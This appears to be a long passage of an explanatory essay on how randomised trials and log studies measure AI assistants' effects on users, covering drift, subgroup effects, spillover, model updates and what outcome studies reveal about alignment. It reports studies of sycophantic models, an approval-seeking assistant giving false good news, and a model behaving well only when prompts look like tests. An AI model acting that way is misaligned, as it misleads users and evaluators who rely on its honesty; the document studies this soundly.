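This description is valuable because a trial of a few hundred people could not show that such conversations occur, how they unfold or which subjects they cluster in. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the experiments on flattering answers.

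The logs can't show how Claude affected these people, because they include no similar people who went without those conversations. Someone who thinks their family is plotting against them may have believed it for years, and without Claude might have found agreement on a web forum or talked to a friend who doubted it. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone from one to the next.

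Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm, such as users who sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The researchers think the true figure is probably higher, because people who regret something may not come back to tell the chatbot. But regret after sending a message doesn't prove that Claude had an effect, since people also regret messages they wrote themselves.

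Trends over time have the same problem. Flagged conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025, with a sharp rise around June, shortly after Anthropic released new models. The researchers don't attribute the rise to the models, because the users who give ratings may also have changed.

Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain companies publish only the usage data they want people to see. Letting outsiders analyse the logs helps with this problem. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing the raw text. METR used them, along with Claude's guesses of how long each task would have taken without AI, to estimate how much time coding agents save. It used a similar method on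 its own staff's transcripts.

That guess replaces the missing comparison group. Claude's guesses correlate with the times developers actually took in an earlier study, but that doesn't make them accurate. If every guess were twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect and the estimated speed-up would be double the real one.

The wording of a log analysis can also mislead. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that its tool's summaries of groups of conversations tend to put the worst interpretation on them, so that ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". It advises against using such summaries to judge how common a harm is. The rates in the disempowerment study are less prone to this problem because they come from ratings of individual conversations.

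### What the US regulator asks about medical AI

Regulators have begun to ask how medical AI performs after hospitals start using it. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) invited comments until 1 December 2025 and stated that it was neither draft nor final guidance. It notes that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict performance in a changing clinic. New kinds of patients, new equipment or new guidelines can make a device less accurate, a problem known as drift.

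The FDA asked hospitals and manufacturers which measures of safety and effectiveness they track, over what period, and what makes them investigate further. It asked which data sources they use, including health records, device logs and patients' own reports, and how they balance automated checks with expert review. It also asked how clinicians' habits affect a device over time, which a benchmark can't measure.

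None of the questions covers what patients' results should be compared with. That is reasonable for monitoring, which aims to detect when something has got worse, but a device can stop helping patients while remaining accurate. If nurses gradually stop reading the alerts from a system that catches 85% of infections every year, its accuracy will not change, and patients' recovery rates might even rise because of a better antibiotic. Only a comparison with similar patients treated without the alerts would show that the system no longer helps.

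### When a trial is needed

One way to judge a non-randomised result is to ask how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain it. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding's E-value puts a number on this. If R is the ratio of the two groups' risks, with the larger on top, then

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

If the insurer's members who used the assistant had 10% fewer admissions than non-users, R would be 1/0.9 and E about 1.5. A trait such as living alone could then explain the entire result if it were about 1.5 times as common among non-users and made admission about 1.5 times as likely, which is quite plausible. If the assistant seemed to halve admissions, both figures would have to be about 3.4, and few traits that the insurer hadn't already recorded would be that strongly linked to both use and admission.

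The likely benefits of AI assistants for health or well-being are mostly closer to 10% than to 50%, and people choose whether to use them. Observational data will therefore rarely be enough to establish these benefits, even with millions of records, because a larger dataset narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias from self-selection. A trial is also worth running when the decision is hard to reverse, such as replacing staff with an assistant.

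Non-randomised evidence is good enough for several other purposes. The support study is convincing because the gain was large and immediate, each agent served as their own comparison, and scheduling caused much of the delay in rollout. The Danish study rules out a large effect of chatbots on their users' pay by the end of 2024. Logs are the best place to look for rare harms that nobody thought to test for, and routine monitoring is the only practical way to notice that a device has started to fail.

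The software company could have had stronger evidence with almost no extra work. Its two trainers couldn't teach everyone at once, so it could have drawn names to decide who went first, as in a stepped-wedge trial.

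## Users who differ, effects that spread and models that change

Assigning the support assistant at random would have stopped managers from choosing who got it first, but three other problems can affect any study design, randomised or not. The average gain would still have combined large gains for new agents with almost none for experienced ones. Agents without the assistant could still have copied good replies from colleagues who had it, and the vendor could still have changed the model halfway through.

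### When an average of zero hides gains and harms

A conditional average effect is the average effect among people who share a trait. In Holland's notation,

τ(x) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X = x]

where X is the trait, such as a pupil's earlier grades, and x is one value of it. The overall effect is the average of τ(x) across everyone in the study.

Suppose an AI tutor raises test scores by 5 points among weaker pupils, who would otherwise get stuck, and lowers them by 5 points among stronger pupils, who stop working things out for themselves. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is zero. A head teacher who saw only the average might drop the tutor, when the best decision would be to give it only to the weaker pupils.

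Even within a subgroup, an average gain can hide harm to some users. The average gain of 5 points among weaker pupils could mean that everyone gained 5 points, or that three-quarters gained 10 and a quarter lost 10. A trial can't easily distinguish these cases, because nobody sees the same pupil's score both with and without the tutor.

### Why subgroup differences need such large trials

Andrew Gelman, a statistician, explains the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An interaction here is the difference between the effects in two subgroups. Take a trial with N people, half of them novices and half experts, in which half of each subgroup gets the assistant. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, the standard errors are:

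- average effect, from two groups of N/2: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N
- difference between the subgroups' effects, from four groups of N/4: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The difference therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. If it is also half as large, its ratio to its standard error is four times smaller. That ratio grows with the square root of N, so the trial needs 4², or 16, times as many people. Larger differences are easier to detect:

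| Effect on novices | Effect on experts | Average | Difference | Sample needed to detect the difference, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same |

*Principles and Guidelines*, a set of 33 guidelines for trials of AI, advises researchers to expect to need about four times the sample to detect a difference between subgroups. That is enough only if one subgroup gains about three times as much as the other. The customer-support study was closer to the bottom row of the table, so its pattern was unusually easy to find.

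A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size between two equal subgroups. If it does detect one, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach statistical significance. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. By the formulas above, a trial of that size can reliably detect an average effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, but a difference between the subgroups would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to be detected as reliably.

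Testing each subgroup separately can suggest a difference between them that a direct test does not support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half had AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. On a cell culture task, better nonverbal reasoning significantly predicted success without AI (odds ratio 1.95, P = 0.020) but not with it (1.84, P = 0.075). The two odds ratios are almost equal, and a direct test of the difference gave P = 0.90, so these results are not evidence that AI makes reasoning ability matter less. The researchers found no trait that changed the effect of AI, though a trial of this size could detect only very large differences.

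*Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing subgroups in advance, testing directly whether the effect differs between them, and measuring people's expertise and skill with AI before assigning them to groups. In trials with fewer than 500 people, researchers should also randomise separately within each level of skill, so that chance doesn't put most of the experts in one group.

Skill with AI is awkward to use for this because it changes. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI, but thought the same beginner might do well after six months of practice. Before randomising participants, Hong and colleagues gave them all four hours of training in using language models. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment.

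### The effect on people who follow their assignment

As well as the effect of offering an assistant, researchers can sometimes estimate its effect on compliers, the people who use it if the trial offers it and don't otherwise. Suppose a firm offers an assistant to a random half of its staff, and some of the others use a similar one on their phones:

| Type of person | Share of staff | Success if offered | Success if not offered |
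|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI either way | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses AI only if offered (complier) | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Never uses AI | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone | 100% | 72% | 68% |

The firm can't tell which type each person is. But the offer changes behaviour only among compliers, so the whole 4-point difference must come from them. AI use is 60% in the offered group and 20% in the other, so the same division as in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial gives

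effect on compliers = (72 − 68) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 10 points

Comparing users in the offered group with non-users in the other group would give 80% against 62.5%, a difference of 17.5 points, because the keenest users were already more successful.

The calculation assumes that the offer affects success only through use, and that nobody uses AI only when the firm doesn't offer it. It also leaves out the 20% who use AI whether or not it's offered, because the trial has no results for them without AI. They may be the heaviest users, whose results the firm most wants to understand.

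Dividing by 0.4 multiplies both the estimate and the width of its confidence interval by 2.5, so the evidence that the assistant works is no stronger than before. To detect the same effect of use, this trial needs 6.25 times as many people (1/0.4²) as one with full compliance.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends intention-to-treat as the main analysis and the complier effect as a check. It suggests defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. As in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, a strict cut-off will overstate the effect if people just below it also benefit.

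Hong and colleagues used a simpler method, a per-protocol analysis, which kept only the people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In the full comparison, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture (P = 0.059). Among regular attenders, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The second result may be biased because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew their group, so AI could have affected who stayed. This concern is modest because the analysis dropped similar numbers from each group (13 and 12).

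### When the control group benefits too

Control participants may use another assistant, which Paskov and colleagues call contamination. They may also pick up answers and habits from coworkers who have an assistant, which is called spillover. If an assistant adds 10 points and the control group gains 3 points from shared templates, the trial measures a gain of only 7. The same effect would make a harmful assistant look less harmful.

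Contamination is a particular concern in safety research. The biology trial tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could contribute to making a virus, so contamination would have made the models look safer than they are. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's laptops and network, and the two groups worked in separate spaces. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

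Spillover can also inflate an estimate. Suppose two halves of a sales team compete for 100 customers and normally win 50 each. One half is given an assistant and wins 60, leaving 40 for the other. The measured advantage is 20 customers, but the firm has made no extra sales. The estimate can also be inflated if people in the control group are disappointed at not getting the assistant and stop trying. If they try harder to prove they don't need AI, the measured difference shrinks.

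Whether contamination is an error depends on what the study is meant to estimate. A hospital where half the doctors already use a free chatbot may want to know what a paid assistant would add. Doctors who keep using the free one are then the right comparison group, and a small estimated effect may be correct. The same estimate would be wrong for someone who wants to compare AI with no AI.

### Randomising teams or sites

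Giving the assistant to whole teams keeps most shared answers within one group, but the trial then needs more people because of the design effect described for the Kenyan trial. With teams of 10 and an intracluster correlation of 0.05, it needs 1.45 times as many people as a trial that randomizes individuals.

Randomising individuals can require even more people than randomising teams if much of the benefit spreads to the control group. If the control group gets 30% of the benefit, the trial needs about twice as many people to detect the smaller effect (1/0.7²), and its estimate is still 30% too low. With these teams of 10, randomising teams needs fewer people once more than about 17% of the benefit spreads. For sites of 50 people with the same correlation, the threshold rises to about 46%.

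A trial can also measure spillover by giving the assistant to nobody in some teams, a random half of the members in others and everyone in the rest. People without it in the half-assigned teams differ from those in the no-AI teams only in having colleagues who use it, so the gap in outcomes between these two groups is the spillover. Comparing teams where everyone has the assistant with teams where nobody does gives the effect of a full rollout, which is probably what an employer most wants to know.

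Randomising teams does not stop people in the control teams from using a public chatbot. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study in which participants could admit without penalty that they had used AI. Bonuses for good work make a trial more realistic, but they give the control group more reason to cheat.

### Effects of repeated use

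An effect can also spread from one decision to the same person's next, as it did when Kenyan clinical officers learned from their alerts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose four estimands for this situation, each comparing people at the same date. Suppose that, after six months, doctors make the right decision 70% of the time if they have never had AI, 78% if they are using it for the first time, 74% if they have had it throughout, and 66% if they have just lost it.

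| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | AI throughout v never | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Immediate | First use of AI v never | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Habituation | AI throughout v first use | 74 − 78 = −4 |
| Skilling | AI just removed v never | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that reported only the global effect of +4 would not show that the assistant helps twice as much on first use, and that doctors then benefit less, perhaps because they start ignoring its alerts. Changing the alerts might recover some of the loss. The colonoscopy studies tried to measure the skilling effect.

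Randomising cases instead of doctors can give the wrong answer here. Every doctor has AI for about half of their cases, so the trial includes no doctors who haven't used it. If using it half the time changes doctors as much as using it all the time, the trial compares 74% with AI to 66% without it and shows a gain of 8 points, double the global effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have AI, some never do, some start on staggered dates and others stop on staggered dates. This provides the groups needed for all four comparisons, including people who have never had AI. An ordinary stepped-wedge trial eventually has no such people left. The estimates are less precise because the design divides people into more groups. A parallel trial can be more efficient for estimating the global effect alone.

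Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with users changing their behaviour over time. Their proposal assumes that the algorithm makes one recommendation for each decision and doesn't change during the trial. Most chatbots meet neither condition, but the four questions still apply to them.

### Pinned versions and logged updates

Paskov and colleagues list nine challenges for trials of AI, and they consider only one, changes to the system during a study, specific to language models. One interviewee noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, but could no longer access the earlier version to compare.

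The simplest remedy is a pinned version, a snapshot of the model that the developer agrees not to change during the trial. Everyone assigned to AI then gets the same model. Pinning works well for an experiment that lasts an afternoon or a few weeks. Over a year, the developer may withdraw the snapshot, or it may become so outdated that the result is of little use to anyone choosing a product.

If researchers can't pin the version, they can log each update and run the same test prompts every day to catch unannounced changes. They can also make the estimand the effect of access to the current assistant, whatever the vendor supplies. Suppose an assistant raises scores by 2 points in each of the first six weeks and by 6 points in the last two, after an update. The average effect is 3 points:

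(6 × 2 + 2 × 6) / 8 = 3

Three points is the correct effect of eight weeks' access, but neither version of the model had that effect, and someone who subscribes afterwards should expect about 6 points. Researchers could analyse the periods before and after the update separately, but people also had more practice in the second period, so the new model might not have caused the increase.

If an update reaches everyone with the assistant on the same day, they can still be compared with the control group. The comparison is harder to interpret if keen users switch to the new version while others stay on the old one, because a difference between the two versions' results may then come from the kinds of people using them.

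### What trial reports leave out

Readers can judge these problems only if researchers report which system people used. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to medicine's standard checklist for trial reports. Under one item, researchers report the version of the algorithm, whether it changed during the trial, what changed and why. The guideline doesn't cover systems that learn continuously from new data, because healthcare had no tangible examples of them in 2020.

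Compliance with the version item is poor. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024) reviewed 65 trials and found high compliance overall, but only about 20% for the version item. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 reports of medical trials and found that 17 (23%) fully met the item. To fully meet it, a report had to answer every relevant part, but nearly all the reports at least named the model family.

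A name such as "GPT-4" doesn't identify what patients or doctors used. Ko and colleagues point out that several versions have had that name, and that a model can behave differently on a website than through a programming interface (API). The system prompt, which is the developer's or researchers' standing instructions to the model, also affects its answers, but only 20 of the 74 reports gave it.

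An assistant's settings also affect its answers. Ko and colleagues cite an experiment that gave GPT-4o the same four emergency cases 250 times at each of five levels of "temperature", a setting that controls how much its answers vary. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the accuracy of its leading diagnosis from 100% to 89.4% and increased the average number of different diagnoses from 4.5 to about 26. Researchers can follow CONSORT-AI in full without reporting the system prompt or the temperature, which can leave readers unable to reproduce the assistant.

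### Four new models in eight weeks

The biology trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, counts four frontier models launched in that time. Participants in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including new ones as they came out. GPT-5 was available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The trial therefore estimated the effect of access to the leading models of that summer.

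In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, so the trial was far too small for the much lower rates that occurred. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, too few for a useful comparison of results before and after GPT-5 arrived.

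The trial shows that these models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. It is weak evidence against a smaller benefit, especially since the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. It is even weaker evidence about current models, because the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the newest model in the trial came out.

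### Can trials keep up?

METR proposes running such trials about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests for each model in between. The trials would show how far the benchmarks can be trusted. This schedule works only if a developer can still act on a late result, for example by strengthening the safeguards on a model it hosts. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

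A standing team could shorten the wait. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so a team that kept its laboratory, tasks and recruitment running could add a new model fairly cheaply. But dividing the same number of participants among more models would make each comparison less precise. METR also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out.

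Short trials would produce faster results for tasks that take an hour. They would have been too short for the biology trial's core tasks, which few people finished in eight weeks, and they can't measure outcomes such as a year's learning or recovery from a long illness. For those outcomes, the best estimand is probably the effect of access to the current assistant.

Pooling trials of successive models makes the estimate more precise, but possibly less relevant. Suppose four half-yearly trials find gains of 0, 2, 4 and 6 points, each with a standard error of 4. The pooled average is 3 points with a standard error of 2, but it describes the past two years, and the latest model may be twice as helpful. Fitting a straight line instead predicts a gain of 8 points for the next model, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 18, assuming the trend continues.

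Hong and colleagues used partial pooling to analyse their laboratory tasks, pulling the tasks' estimates towards each other as the Kenyan trial's model did with its clinics. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A standing trial could use partial pooling across model versions.

A standing trial would also have to keep recruiting control participants, because people without the assistant change too. They get better at using AI, and AI spreads into ordinary software, so comparing a 2027 model with a control group from 2025 would mix the model's effect with two years of other changes. In programming, where some developers already refuse to work without AI, the team might have to compare each new model with the previous one.

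## What outcome studies can show about alignment

A standing trial might find that pupils with the latest AI tutor learn more than pupils without it. This result would directly support only the claim that the tutor improved learning. A school might also conclude that the tutor did so because it acts as teachers and pupils intend, or that it will keep improving learning in other schools and subjects. These two claims are closer to what people mean by alignment, and they need evidence about the model's behaviour and about how new settings differ from the trial.

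### Why neither success nor failure settles it

A trial that finds no benefit doesn't show that the assistant is misaligned. People may have ignored its advice, as the Kenyan clinical officers often did. The model may have lacked the information to help, even if it followed its users' intentions closely. The trial may also have been too small to detect a real benefit.

A measured benefit doesn't show that an assistant is aligned, because an assistant trained to win approval will often help people too. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions, one giving the answer most likely to help and the other giving the answer most likely to please. For 950 of the questions, users soon find out whether the answer worked, so the helpful answer is also the pleasing one and both assistants give it. For the other 50, users can't check the answer and would rather hear good news, so the second assistant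 tells them good news.

If a helpful answer earns one point and false good news loses two, the helpful assistant scores 1,000 and the approval-seeking one scores 850. Both would look successful when compared with having no assistant. In a trial that used only the 950 checkable questions, they would score the same, however many people took part.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, state the general problem mathematically. Let o be everything a study observes, with distribution p(o), and let z be a hidden mechanism, such as what training led the model to pursue. Any account of how the mechanism relates to the observations, q(z | o), gives a joint distribution

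p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Summing over z always gives p(o), so every such account fits the data equally well. Researchers can't determine which is right by collecting more data of the same kind. They need either a well-supported assumption that rules some accounts out or a new kind of observation, such as the assistants' answers to the other 50 questions.

### Randomising how an assistant behaves

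*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines its subject as trials of the effect of AI access or use. Such trials measure the combined effect of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Researchers come closest to testing alignment when they keep the model's capability the same, randomly assign people to versions with different dispositions, such as flattery, candour or caution, and measure the users' outcomes.

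In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering version of GPT-4o, a neutral version, a version that challenged their views, or no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose topics where uncritical agreement could be harmful.

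People who used the flattering version were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had preregistered this measure only as exploratory. They found no significant difference in time spent with others, in how well people felt others understood them, or in intellectual humility. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. A developer that followed most users' choice would therefore have picked the version that may have been worse for them.

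In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. A steering vector is a pattern of activity associated with a trait, which researchers can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken that trait. Here the trait was relationship-seeking, which included simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five steering strengths, and the participants talked to the model every weekday for four weeks.

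| Outcome | Relationship-seeking v relationship-avoiding versions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging users found it (0–100) | +7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| How helpful users found it (0–100) | +0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

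The trait made the model more appealing and increased people's wish for AI companionship, but had no detectable benefit for their health. Among the several strengths tested, appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate one, which a trial of only the two extremes would have missed.

### When the task doesn't test the trait

Researchers also have to check that the versions are equally capable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested each version before giving it to users. In one of their two user studies, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

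| | Objective | No special instructions | Mildly flattering | Strongly flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general knowledge | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct after a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Improvement in users' emails (0–5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The versions had about the same amount of knowledge but behaved very differently under pressure. Even so, when another AI model graded the final emails, their quality did not differ detectably.

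This is weak evidence that flattery is harmless. The emails were complaints about the wrong headphones and noisy neighbours, so users had little reason to insist on a false claim. A disposition like flattery can affect outcomes only in tasks where it comes into play. In a trial where people asked about a dangerous drug combination and insisted it was safe, the same difference between versions could matter a great deal.

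In the other study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions and found the objective one less respectful and less satisfying. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or how the model expressed it, because the instructions changed both. A factorial design like the UK advice trial's could separate the two by testing four versions, each either warm or cool and either quick to agree or independent in its judgment. If people rated the warm, independent version as highly as the warm, agreeable one, the problem would be tone, and a developer could fix it without making the model less honest.

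### What a result would justify

If a candid version of an assistant produces better outcomes than a flattering one, the developer has good evidence that the change helped the users studied on the tasks studied, and a good reason to ship the candid version. The result doesn't show that the candid version is aligned, because it could still be careless with private information or bad at admitting ignorance.

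A result from a model instructed to be candid might not apply to one trained to be candid. A model can follow instructions less closely in a long conversation or when a user contradicts them, which is partly why Kirk and colleagues used steering vectors. Even if candour helped users on average, it might not help every user.

Some dispositions also involve a trade-off that a trial can measure, but the trial can't determine whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose that for every 10,000 people, a more cautious medical assistant gets ten more to hospital in time but sends 500 more to a doctor unnecessarily. Whether that is better depends on how much people value each outcome and who pays for the extra visits.

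### No harm among 4,693 patients

In the Kenyan trial, reviewers judged that the AI tool had caused none of the serious adverse events, which were hospitalisations and deaths. The main analysis included 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool. If the true risk per patient is p, the chance of seeing no such events among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none is

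p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30. For the Kenyan trial, the 95% upper limit is 3/4,693, or about 640 events per million patients. Showing that the risk is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 patients without an event.

The limit is higher for smaller groups. Only 260 patients were under a year old, so the limit for them is 3/260, or more than 1%. The rule also treats patients as independent. The investigators planned for a design effect of 1.5, and if that applied to these events too, the overall limit would rise to about 960 per million.

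*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many people they followed, and for how long. In the Kenyan study, follow-up lasted 14 days, and reviewers had to judge whether the tool had caused each event, which is difficult when the harm is a missed diagnosis.

Comparing all serious events between the groups avoids that judgement but is much less precise. There were 14 events with the tool and 17 without it, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94). The upper end of that interval would mean roughly 3,400 extra serious events per million patients. The University of Birmingham announced that the tool "was safe", and the paper's abstract uses the same word. But in the discussion, Agweyu and colleagues write that the lack of a difference shouldn't be read as evidence of equal safety.

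### What a non-inferiority margin adds

A result of "no significant difference" can come from a safe tool or from a trial too small to detect harm. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains how a margin helps to tell these apart. Before the trial, researchers set the margin, which is the largest worsening they would accept. The new treatment is "non-inferior" only if the whole confidence interval stays within that margin. *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial*, a protocol for testing a ChatGPT-based chatbot that helps people prepare for a colonoscopy, uses margins of 1.1 points on a bowel-preparation score and a 10% difference in risk.

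The Kenyan investigators set no margin. Their interval for treatment failure ran from 13 fewer to 1 more failure per 1,000 patients, so the tool would have met a margin of five extra failures per 1,000. Choosing that margin now would be much less convincing than setting it before the results were known, because it could be chosen to fit them.

Testing a margin for serious events would require a far larger trial. The earlier sample-size formula still works if the margin replaces the difference to detect. If the serious-event rate is 0.4%, the margin is one extra event per 1,000 patients and the tool makes no difference, each group needs about 62,500 patients, before allowing for clustering.

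Axelsson warns that a poorly delivered treatment can look non-inferior because nobody really received it. Suppose an assistant would cause ten extra failures per 1,000 patients if clinicians always followed its advice, but they follow it only a fifth of the time. A trial would find about two extra failures per 1,000, and with enough patients the assistant would meet a non-inferiority margin of five. If the hospital then coached its staff to follow the advice more often, the harm would grow.

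Margins can also allow small losses to add up across versions. If a developer compares each new model version only with the last and accepts a loss of up to two points, four successive versions could each lose one point and still pass, leaving users four points worse off. This is a serious drawback of using the previous version as the comparator when a no-AI group is impractical. Developers could reduce the risk by also comparing each version with a fixed older one while it remains available.

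### Harms that user outcomes miss

Trials mostly measure outcomes for the people who use the assistant, but its harms may fall on others. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattered users were less willing to repair a damaged relationship, but the experiments didn't include the other person in the dispute. Researchers could recruit couples or flatmates, randomise one person's assistant and measure how both fare. Some harms are spread too widely for this design to detect. An assistant that persuades clinicians to prescribe more antibiotics could satisfy every patient in a trial while making infections harder to treat across the country.

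An assistant can be well aligned with its user and still harm other people. If it helps a fraudster write more convincing letters, the fraudster's outcome improves, and an outcome study that includes only users would count this as a success.

Short studies can miss harms that develop slowly. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people talked to the model only once. A month later, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on these people's wish for AI companionship (+1.3 points), compared with +5.8 points after a month of regular use. Even a month-long trial may miss effects that take years to develop.

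People can also disagree about whose outcome counts. A tutor that halves the time homework takes may please a pupil and worry the teacher. Researchers can measure what each cares about, but combining the results into one score requires weights. Mukundan and colleagues point out that those weights define what the score means, and that no statistical test can show they are the right ones. Reporting the pupil's and teacher's outcomes separately at least makes the disagreement visible.

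Finally, some situations never arise during a study. If an assistant behaves badly in a situation that occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 4,693 conversations has less than a 5% chance of including that situation. If the situation requires something the trial version couldn't do, such as moving money, the chance is zero. The rule of three doesn't account for these situations, because it assumes future cases resemble those already observed.

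### The argument for regulators

Mukundan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to regulation. They accept that a randomised trial can give strong evidence of a benefit even if no one understands how the model works. But they argue that regulators should approve only the claim the trial tested, which is about a particular intervention, outcome and setting.

A trial could show that AI-written summaries save clinicians time without showing that they preserve the meaning of the record. A summary that changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" may save time but mislead the next doctor. In a study of 100 emergency visits, 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although reviewers rated the average potential harm as low.

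If a trial finds that clinicians diagnose better with an AI, the result applies to the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that it tested. The clinicians may have caught the model's mistakes, so the trial doesn't support letting the model diagnose alone. Applying the result to a new hospital requires further evidence about which differences between the hospitals matter.

They propose a "Validity Case", a document in which an institution states its claim, the evidence for it and the uses it supports. The institution would also specify what happens if the evidence fails, such as narrowing the permitted use or reconsidering past decisions.

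When a clinic plans to keep using the same version of an AI assistant in the same way, there is a good case for relying on evidence that it helps patients recover, even if no one knows why it helps. Patients care most about recovering, and a regulator that demanded a full explanation first would delay useful tools. The case is much weaker when the developer plans to remove the clinician, give the assistant new powers or replace the model, because the benefit may have depended on the part being changed.

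### Why both kinds of test are needed

Outcome studies have an advantage as evidence about alignment because they cover ordinary use of the assistant, with real consequences. They include cases in which a user leaves out a symptom or a clinician spots a bad recommendation. They also make it harder for a model to pass by behaving well only when a prompt looks like a test.

Outcome studies can also show when an alarming test result has led to little harm. In a review of 1,469 records from the same Kenyan clinics in 2024, Agweyu and colleagues found potentially harmful AI advice in 115. The advice appeared at least partly in the final notes of 67 of those cases, but follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. By the rule of three, though, the risk of harm in such cases could still be as high as 3/67, or about 4.5%. If the clinics had tracked only patient outcomes, they wouldn't have known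 about the bad advice or had the chance to correct it.

Testing the model directly also lets developers study rare situations before anyone gets hurt. A developer can present a one-in-100,000 situation a thousand times in an afternoon, changing one detail at a time. But these tests cover only what somebody thought to include. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

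The two methods are most useful in sequence. Naveed and Fain's test showed that one version gave in to pressure far more often than another, which makes that trait worth randomising. The next trial should use a task where giving in could leave the user worse off.
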